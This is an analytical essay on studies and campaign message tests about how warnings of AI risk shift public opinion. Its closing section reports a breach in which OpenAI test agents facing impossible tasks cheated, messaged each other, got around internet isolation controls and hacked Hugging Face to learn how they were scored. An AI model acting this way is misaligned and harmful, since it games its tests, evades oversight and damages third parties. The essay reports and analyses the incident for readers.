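The experiments also provide no evidence about what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts the result as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but leaves open whether it affects funding, expertise and what regulators attend to. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A minister could neglect biased software even if every voter remained worried about it, and testing for that would require budgets and legislative records.

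Participants in every group thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, but gave both about the same score for impact. That is odd if they took the existential statements literally, since few present harms are as bad as the end of humanity. Perhaps most people put anything very bad near the top of a ten-point scale, in which case the scores can't show how much worse they think extinction would be.

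### Whole articles about benefits or risks

For *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. They used mock news articles of just over 400 words, which gave readers more reasons for a claim than a headline does. One article promised more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same topics but warned, for instance, that students might never learn to write and might spend more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

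On a seven-point scale, the favourable article made people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.40 points more positive, while the unfavourable article made them 0.80 points more negative. Support for developing AI rose by 0.24 points after the favourable article and fell by 0.67 after the unfavourable one. (The paper reports the same two figures for people's views on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which could be a coincidence or an error.) The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one did not reduce it.

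Bad news changed people's answers more than good news did on all of these questions. It also affected their trust that science solves problems, which fell by 0.22, while agreement that scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI rose by 0.31. The favourable article changed neither. Publishing an alarming article about AI might therefore also reduce trust in science.

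The comparison with the control group is flawed because Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skim. The people who remained in the two reading groups were therefore more patient or more interested than those in the control group, and might have answered differently anyway. Comparing the two reading groups with each other is safer because the same rule applied to both. Their expectations of AI's effects differed by 1.2 points.

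An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), found a much smaller effect. Some participants read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, and others read one saying that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59 percent after the hopeful sentence, 55 percent after the frightening one and 58 percent among those who read neither. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing robots from films, but according to the paper's abstract these did not influence opinion.

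A sentence that mentioned the end of humanity had less effect than 400 words about schools, jobs and surveillance. The two experiments were years apart and used different scales, so comparing them directly is unreliable, but the most likely reason is that the longer text gave readers more to learn. Palm and colleagues can't say which part of the longer text had the effect, because each article combined many claims.

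### Fear and hope

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Johanna reports her Oxford master's dissertation on whether to frighten people when warning them about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version focused only on the risks, the hope version described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

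The fear version raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed version and then the hope version. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9 percent of people given the fear version rated the existential risk at 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. People given the fear version were a third as likely as the control group to rate it at 1.

This is some evidence against the idea that frightening people about death makes them reject the message. Terror management theory predicts that readers will deny a threat while they are thinking about it, and readers did find the fear version less credible than the others. But widespread denial should have increased the number of 1s. Any rejection was too weak to cancel the overall effect, at least in the minutes after reading.

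All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI above the control group's level. Support was highest after the hope version, but the differences between the three articles were not significant, so the data do not establish that hope works better than fear. An automatically generated summary below the forum post omits this and credits the hopeful appeal with greater support for regulation. Johanna's analysis suggests that the hope version did well because it was more credible and made regulation seem more effective. Participants who felt more fear also tended to support regulation more.

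The fear version increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Fearful feelings predicted more support for a pause, and hopeful feelings predicted less. Both the fear and hope versions made people slightly more likely to say they would read about the subject or talk to someone about it.

Johanna calls the work highly imperfect. She had one summer for it and says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, pointed out that she used only one article for each emotion, so some other property of the articles might explain the differences. For example, the hope version gave readers facts about ways to reduce the risk, and learning that remedies exist gives readers a reason to support them, whatever they feel. To isolate the effect of emotion, all the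 articles would need to mention the same remedies and differ only in tone.

### Arguments with and without their counterarguments

Few experiments have tested the arguments that specialists use. AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of AI researchers, tested ten of them in a poll of about 570 Americans, which it calls "small and scrappy". In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

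One AI Impacts argument is that humans will build AI systems that pursue goals by themselves, without working out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. These systems would be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals, and would then control most of the future and direct it against humanity's long-run interests. One counterargument is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so its defenders need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

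In the first round, participants saw the counterarguments along with the argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve left them unchanged. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. Many who lowered their estimates also said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall.

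In the largest round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20 percent went up, 15 percent went down and 65 percent did not change. The average rose by about 1.3 percent, presumably percentage points. The changes are small, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 about six or seven times in a hundred.

The AI Impacts results do not show that counterarguments are stronger than arguments, because the study compared separate rounds, did not assign people at random to see the counterarguments, and had only 40 people in the first round. People may also lower their estimates when they see that objections exist, whatever the objections are. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply. If estimates then returned to where they started, much of the effect would come simply from which side had the last word.

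AI Impacts also included a control, an "argument" that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was third worst at raising estimates of catastrophe, as one would hope, but respondents rated it third most compelling. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that it is a compelling argument that AI will contribute to music. Respondents may have been answering the question as the poll asked it.

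The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as the speed of change or people building catastrophic tools. Arguments about hostile or uncontrolled AI agents did less well. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. Its wording was that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to extinction, but participants' average starting estimate was 24 percent, so anyone near that average had a good reason to lower their estimate.

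#### How the answer box moved the answer

Some participants typed their estimate into a text box, others used a slider, and others clicked a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. The method affected both the estimates and how often they changed.

People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions. AI Impacts's explanation is that it is hard to return a slider to the same spot if you don't remember the number. Someone who meant 30 percent both times may leave it at 27 and then at 33, which looks like a change of mind. Such errors should roughly cancel in the average, but they inflate the share of people who seem to have changed their minds.

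Buttons hide some changes and exaggerate others. A person who goes from 6 to 24 percent clicks the same button twice, while one who goes from 24 to 26 clicks a different one. The researcher also has to turn each range into a number. The ordinary midpoint of 5 and 25 is 15, but the geometric mean, which is close to what AI Impacts used, is

√(5 × 25) ≈ 11.

People who answered with buttons also gave much lower estimates before they had read any argument. The buttons included "below 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent", and AI Impacts thinks these made low answers seem more acceptable. If an answer format can change estimates this much, a shift of one or two points after an argument is hard to interpret, and estimates from surveys that used different formats are not comparable.

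### An evening at Harvard

The largest reported estimates come from a book event. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spoke for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at the start and the end. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match 89 of them across both surveys.

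The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. People answered in ranges, so the median moved by only one range, from 40–60 to 60–80 percent. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

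Newcomers were the most likely to raise their estimates. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22 percent raised them and 3 percent lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to show a trend.

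The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and most were already worried. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a national poll of American voters in 2023. The audience's median of 70 percent therefore cannot be used to estimate what the public, or Harvard, believes. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5 percent on a similar question, though they were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The size of the shift may also differ in other audiences, since people who come to hear an author are probably readier to agree with him. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the matched group would look more persuaded than the whole audience was.

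The lack of a control group limits the result in another way. Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting hypothesis than if rises and falls were equally likely. The figure comes from the 35 people who changed their answers:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

It is strong evidence that answers tended to rise, but it does not help explain why. People who had just listened to the author may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this possibility, which anonymity reduces but does not eliminate. The mood of the room or answering the same question twice could also have affected the answers. A second audience that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture would have shown how much answers change when people do not hear the arguments.

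Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares regard this as a sign that people updated their beliefs. That may be right, but people also become more confident when a skilled speaker persuades them with a bad argument.

### Bias or a reasonable response

In all these studies, at least some people probably changed their minds because they had learned something relevant. The Harvard pattern is roughly what one would expect from people who were learning, because an argument is news only to someone who hasn't heard it. The size of the shift is not absurd either. Bayes's rule says that

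odds after = odds before × P(what you heard | danger is real) ÷ P(what you heard | danger is not real).

Someone who moves from 50 to 57 percent has gone from even odds to about 1.3 to 1. They have treated an hour of argument as very weak evidence, only about 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

Even that could be too much. Soares would presumably have given much the same talk whether or not his listeners had good reason to believe him, and everyone there knew he would argue for his book. People who expect a persuasive case learn little from hearing one, and if they can predict that a talk will raise their estimate, they should raise it beforehand.

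Other results are harder to defend as learning. A slider gives people no information about AI. In the AI Impacts poll, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 26 percent to zero. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about harm from AI increased concern more when they had an identifiable victim than when they gave statistics about many victims. Readers found the individual stories more vivid, and this explained the difference. If the statistics described more harm, they were the better reason for concern.

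To separate bias from learning, researchers need to know in advance how a reasonable reader would respond. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tried to find the message that moves people furthest, for campaigners to use, but that doesn't show how a reasonable reader would respond. One approach is to vary the quality of the argument. Half the participants would read a sound argument, and half would read one of the same length, just as alarming and with the same conclusion, but with a step that plainly doesn't follow. Readers who respond to reasons should change their views more after the sound one. The music argument in the AI Impacts poll was an early attempt, but it had a different conclusion, so people could find it convincing without making a mistake.

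Researchers could also give everyone the same arguments and counterarguments and vary only the order. If those who read the warning last gave higher risk estimates, the order would be the reason. A second survey a month later would show whether a shift outlasts the mood that came with it.

The most direct test would measure whether a message makes readers' forecasts more accurate. People would read a warning, an optimistic article or something irrelevant, then estimate the probability of AI developments that can be checked within a year, such as a system passing a particular test or a company reporting a particular kind of accident. Researchers would score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. A message that gave readers useful information should lower their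 average score, while one that only frightened or reassured them should not. Researchers can't score forecasts of extinction this way, and a reader who becomes better at predicting next year's accidents may still be wrong about the end of the century.

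## What campaigners' message tests found

Campaigners also run experiments on how to talk about AI, but they start with a goal and look for the message that brings an audience closest to it. The sponsors of three tests published since November 2025 had such different goals that the same result could be a success for one and a failure for another.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that specialises in advising campaigners, wrote *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) for those who want people to see biased AI as a matter of social justice. The institute treats fear of an AI takeover as an obstacle. Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, wanted the public to demand rules that would reduce catastrophic risks, and looked for whichever topic would get people to act. In *Topline AI-related findings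 from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious looked for a case for safety rules and wanted both conservative and liberal listeners to find catastrophic risks plausible.

### Echoes and amplifiers

The FrameWorks research involved 8,255 people in the United States. Most took part in three survey experiments, and the others gave interviews, joined group discussions or answered a pilot survey.

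The institute recommends two metaphors, both about bias. The first is that AI "echoes" its training data. For example, police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they patrol heavily, so a program that learns from arrest records will predict more crime there and send more police. The metaphor is supposed to direct blame at society as the source of the bias. The institute tells speakers to name society explicitly, because listeners who imagine an echo of one person's prejudice will blame the programmers. The second metaphor is that AI "amplifies" bias by applying it faster and to more people.

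These two beat a long list of alternatives. In 50 interviews in December 2022, the researchers tried seven metaphors, including a telescope, steroids, a rigged game and a saw whose groove drifts further and further off course. Another compared AI to a filmgoer who can spot the villain by his looks. The surveys also tested data mining and a program that shreds data and tapes it back together.

In the surveys, the researchers randomly assigned people to read either a short message or nothing. Everyone then rated statements such as "Biased AI processes can cause harm to racial and ethnic minorities", and the researchers combined the ratings into scores from 0 to 100. The table shows the published results for the two metaphors.

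| Message | Belief | Change from control (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 (not significant) |
| Echo, plus a claim about power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 (p below 0.05) |
| Amplification | AI is unbiased | −3.99 (p below 0.05) |
| Amplification | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 (p below 0.10) |

These results don't show that the metaphors caused the changes, because the control group read nothing and no group read the same claims in literal words. The echo alone made no clear difference. The version that worked also included a new claim, that the powerful have lots of control and everyone else has very little, and that claim, rather than the metaphor, may well explain the extra effect. The largest change the institute published, 7.24 percent, came from a message that explained that AI is only as good as its training data, with no echo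 or amplifier.

The institute's third survey could have provided a much cleaner test. One group read that society's biases are "often echoed" in AI results, and another read an almost identical text that said "often amplified". But the institute published comparisons only with people who had read nothing. The choice of word matters because it changes the factual claim. "Echoed" implies that AI repeats existing bias without making it worse, while "amplified" implies that it makes the bias worse, and which is true depends on the system.

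Some of the results may also be due to chance. The three surveys tested 32 messages. If the researchers checked each message against five sets of questions, they made 160 comparisons, and about eight would have passed the 0.05 threshold even if no message had any effect. They don't mention correcting for this.

The survey dates also seem to conflict. In its methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute says it ran the survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, but also that it held group discussions in August 2023, after the first survey, and used them to refine messages for later testing. The surveys may have run from July 2023 to March 2024, which would fit everything else. If the printed dates are right, the first survey may have taken place before the release of ChatGPT. Either way, the answers were more than two years old when the institute published its advice in May 2026.

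At least one of the recommended examples also seems to have its facts backwards. The institute suggests telling people that health insurers' programs label patients who have spent little on care as high-risk and therefore deny them extra care, which hurts Black patients because they have often spent less. But schemes that offer extra care normally choose patients with the highest risk scores, so low spending hurts patients by giving them a low score. Someone who believed the example and wanted to fix the problem would look for the wrong fault.

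### A definition that calms people

The FrameWorks Institute's most important advice for the debate about existential risk is to call AI "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", and then add that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. According to the institute, people who had said that AI might one day "take over" were "seemingly reassured" to hear that it has no consciousness. They began to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control.

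The evidence for this comes from the interviews and from group discussions with 36 people. None of the institute's published survey questions is about whether AI threatens humanity. In the pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five similar definitions and answered the questions again. Their understanding improved by the institute's standard, but there was no comparison group that read no definition, so answering the same questions twice might explain some of the improvement. Only 21 percent said their understanding of AI had changed.

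If the definition does calm people, it may do so by correcting a mistake. Someone who fears a takeover only because they think a chatbot has become conscious and resents its makers has a poor reason for the fear and is better off without it.

The main arguments about losing control of AI, however, don't depend on consciousness. The one that AI Impacts put to Americans is about what the systems can do and which goals they pursue. A chess program can beat the world champion even though it is presumably aware of nothing. So the claim that AI isn't conscious doesn't answer the argument, even if it stops a listener from fearing a takeover.

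"Identifying patterns" has the same weakness. It fairly describes how many AI systems learn, but it fits a spam filter as well as a program that can break into computers, so it doesn't tell anyone how dangerous a system is. The institute nevertheless offers its definition as a way to correct the belief that AI is "an intelligent being that poses an existential threat". That belief combines a doubtful description with a forecast on which experts disagree. The institute treats both as mistakes, and so uses a definition to settle the dispute over the forecast.

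The institute says the definition leaves out technical detail and is only meant as a starting point for talking about social effects. It also found that people who hear that AI is unlike a human may conclude that it is free of human error and bias, which is a drawback for the institute's own cause.

The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, tests the public on very different facts about AI from FrameWorks, and each group's test covers the facts that support its own campaign. The institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) counts Americans as better informed if they know that AI can deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown. Just under half got the first right, and fewer got the second. The two groups agree that AI has no human feelings. But a campaigner who follows FrameWorks' advice would avoid describing AI as if it had intentions of its own, which makes it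 hard to explain how AI can deceive people or act to prevent its shutdown.

In August 2026 the FrameWorks Institute turned the advice into a toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which closes with an appeal to "progressive movements". It lists "techno-dystopia" and techno-optimism as two unproductive storylines, and warns against metaphors that imply AI "thinks" or "decides". The experiment by Hou and colleagues gives little reason to expect that dropping such verbs will change people's overall view of AI. The toolkit also has a new definition, in which AI uses patterns to "make predictions or support decisions", but this wording is not among the five that the institute tested in its pilot survey. It fits an insurer's scoring program better than it fits AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer without asking a person to approve each one.

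### Jobs, children and extinction

Most people tell pollsters that they want AI regulation, but few rank AI among the most important problems. Trippenbach and colleagues think that politicians will favour the industry as long as that is the case, so they wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative.

On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. The method is known as maximum difference scaling, and in its simplest form a message's score is

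score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk had the lowest score.

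A forced choice like this can only rank messages against each other. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores have to balance around zero. If all 18 messages had made people keener to sign a petition, several would still have had negative scores. The test therefore shows that Americans found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, which is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Johanna compared warnings with a control group, and her frightening article about catastrophe raised support for a pause in AI development. Kestin and Soares found that 96 percent of the audience at the Harvard event called existential risk from AI a global priority afterwards, although most of them were worried when they arrived.

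The paper's summary also says existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers explain the ranking by saying that people are moved by concrete, immediate harms but not by abstract ones. They add that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced, though they admit they have no direct evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. The explanation doesn't easily fit their own ranking. Weapons of mass destruction ranked above inequality and mental health, even though few Americans have any experience of such weapons and the other two are part of many people's daily lives. The researchers attribute this to worries about global security at the time.

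The choice of sentences may matter as much as the theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. With three messages per theme, one poorly chosen sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

A British trial suggests that the low rank of extinction is not due to chance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports the results. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. These are index scores, apparently scaled so that the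 strongest topic gets 100, and not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

Social Change Lab also had a campaigning purpose. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It planned to avoid the forced choice by showing different harms to different groups and recording actions such as signing a petition. Extinction came last in both tests, although they used different methods and took place in different countries. What worked best differed between them, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme.

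#### What the Seismic surveys add

Much of the case for talking about jobs and children comes from a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs, while 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. AI ranked low among important problems, below war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as one of a wider set of pressures on their lives.

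Seismic Foundation gave the press a more dramatic reading of *On the Razor's Edge*. In the announcement, founder Sander Volten said the data "proves that AI already is a matter of public concern", because people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse. They may well expect that, but they said so after the survey had asked them about AI, and AI's low ranking is better evidence of what they worry about unprompted. A Swedish follow-up, Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026) ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse"), found even gloomier expectations in Sweden than in the other five countries.

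Sources disagree about whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. According to the LessWrong post, Seismic found that it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, despite more warnings about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Seismic's survey among polls in which such concern held steady at around 60 percent. The most likely explanation is that the figures come from different questions. Until someone compares the exact wording, the reported fall is not evidence that warnings have backfired.

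### An incident in place of famous names

In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as their reaction changes. Engagious ran two rounds of these tests, in late July and August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script started with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposed rules.

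The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, details of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face became public. Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the attack, which it reports had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

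Listeners may have had good reason to respond this way, because an actual attack is better evidence of what AI agents can do than a warning from somebody who sells them. But it supports only part of the script. Engagious listed three future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. The attack is most relevant to the third. If it made all three seem equally plausible, some listeners were drawing conclusions it didn't support.

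This finding is only suggestive. Engagious chose participants for its group discussions by politics and sex, so they were not a random sample of Americans, and it published neither their number nor their dial scores. It also changed several parts of the script between rounds. Participants had rejected the July claim that AI makes people dumber, because those who used AI didn't feel dumber. The August script instead called AI "dehumanizing", which scored much better. It also admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction, and Engagious thinks this may have given listeners a familiar reference point. Any of these changes, or other news about AI that summer, could have made the second round go better.

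A proper test would recruit everyone at the same time and randomly assign each person to one of four scripts, which would use either the leaders' warnings or the incident, with or without the admission about science fiction. Researchers can do this with large samples. The study *UK Compass* used dial testing in a survey to compare five policy messages. The strongest messages named who was responsible, the choice they were making, the stakes and what should be done.

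The July results showed that participants supported six specific policies, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those rules may therefore not need to convince people about catastrophic risk. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy.

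Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised, among other things, that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants found it weak. That is little evidence of how the safety script would do against real opponents, who would choose their own arguments and attack the safety script's weak points.

### Persuading and informing

A message persuades people when it moves them towards the sponsor's goal, and informs them when it makes their beliefs more accurate. Researchers can measure the two separately:

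persuasion = average support among readers − average support in the control group

information = average error in the control group − average error among readers.

Engagious and Trippenbach's team measured only how well their messages persuaded people, not whether the messages brought people's beliefs closer to the truth. The FrameWorks researchers came closer to measuring that, but they counted "AI can develop a consciousness" as a misconception, although philosophers still argue about whether it can.

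The two measures can conflict, as with a true news story about a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about children were consistently compelling, and that internet searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 when newspapers reported such a death. They explain this partly by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that this heuristic leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but they still recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", to put AI on the political agenda.

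Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million young users dies this way. Someone guesses five in a million before reading the story and 500 in a million afterwards, so their error grows from 4 to 499 per million. Even if every sentence in the story is true, it has made them much more likely to sign a petition for safety testing while leaving them worse informed about how common these deaths are.

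Campaigners can reply that a rare harm may still deserve a law, and that people shouldn't have to wait for perfect statistics to demand one. That is a good reply if people would still want the law after learning how rare the harm is. Researchers could test this by showing signatories the best available estimate and asking whether they want to withdraw their signatures. Campaigners could also include the estimate in the original message, though fewer people might sign.

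People who sign may also not know what the campaign is for. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over jobs and children will produce independent audits, safety tests and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They warn that the pressure could lead only to age limits for chatbots unless campaigners deliberately connect everyday harms to broader rules. If campaigners explain that connection only to legislators, a parent who signs to protect children will be supporting a plan to prevent extinction without having heard of it.

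## How the Hugging Face breach was described

The attack that horrified many of Engagious's listeners is unusually well documented, but people who had the same facts described it very differently. Some wrote that machines had turned on their makers, and others that a company had carelessly run a dangerous test.

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own AI agents had done it during a test, and said so publicly the next day. Much of the detail comes from two reports published on August 26, one of them by OpenAI. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was written by two employees of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.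 They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

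Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a fault that affects perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs. They looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they got into parts of the systems that run its service and downloaded four private code repositories.

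The two reports give different reasons for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they hardly needed any, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, because they expected a scoring program to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

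OpenAI's report also covers what its staff did. On May 26 one team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27 an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over an internal service, so they shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on July 7, four days before agents broke into Hugging Face.

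### Four descriptions of one event

Most coverage used some version of four descriptions, which imply different things about what the agents were trying to do, who is to blame and what should happen next.

| Description | Intention | Responsibility | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents "went rogue" | They turned against their makers | Mostly the agents | Give AI systems better goals, or stop building them |
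| The agents "escaped" | They wanted to get out | Whoever was guarding them | Stronger barriers |
| The test was badly set up (a "misconfiguration") | None | The company | Better test design and monitoring |
| The system took its assigned objective too far | It was trying to do as it was told | Whoever set the objective | Clearer objectives and different training |

In August, Fortune (2026) wrote of "the rogue AI incident". *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* reports that Nate Soares went further and called it "GPT's first felony". "Rogue" fits in the sense it has in "rogue trader", someone who knowingly breaks the firm's rules. The agents' instructions allowed only one route to the answer, and METR says they "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical". Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* quotes one agent's working notes: "However task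 impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But "rogue" also suggests that the agents had a purpose of their own, whereas they broke into Hugging Face to pass a test that OpenAI had set. METR did not examine whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

"Escape" was just as common. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that AI companies can't guarantee that agents won't "swarm and escape their testing environments". The word correctly implies that somebody was trying to contain the agents, but it also wrongly suggests that they wanted to be free and are still at large. Outside access was a way for them to pass the test. They used other companies' machines but kept running on OpenAI's, and the attack wound down when a large share of the runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at once early on July 12. OpenAI's *The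 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) keeps the accurate part of "escape" by saying that the models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet".

Plenty of evidence supports describing the breach as the result of a badly set up test. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, the missing safeguards made cheating easier, and staff restarted the tests after a serious warning. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. Many security specialists emphasize failures in incident response, as the security research firm IANS does in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

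"Misconfiguration" is too narrow a word for the breach, though, because it suggests a wrong setting that somebody can correct, and the agents also exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. OpenAI's report uses the word for faults in training tasks and security controls in general. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) takes this description furthest, claiming that the agents weren't "cheating" or "hacking" but had not been properly restricted. Poor restrictions help explain how the agents could break in, but they don't mean that the agents weren't hacking.

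The fourth description comes from Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University. *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, by Karl Bode, quotes him as saying that the models pursued their objective "further than their operators anticipated". Of the four, this description best explains the models' motive, which training helps to explain. OpenAI found that one agent earned a reward during training for copying a program it was supposed to recreate, and that cheating became more common as training went on.

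Even so, "too far" is misleading because it suggests that the agents pursued their assigned objective to excess. That objective was to exploit a particular flaw, and the agents tried to get the score without doing so. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which is hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own assignment. OpenAI itself says that messages from other agents caused models to deviate from their goal.

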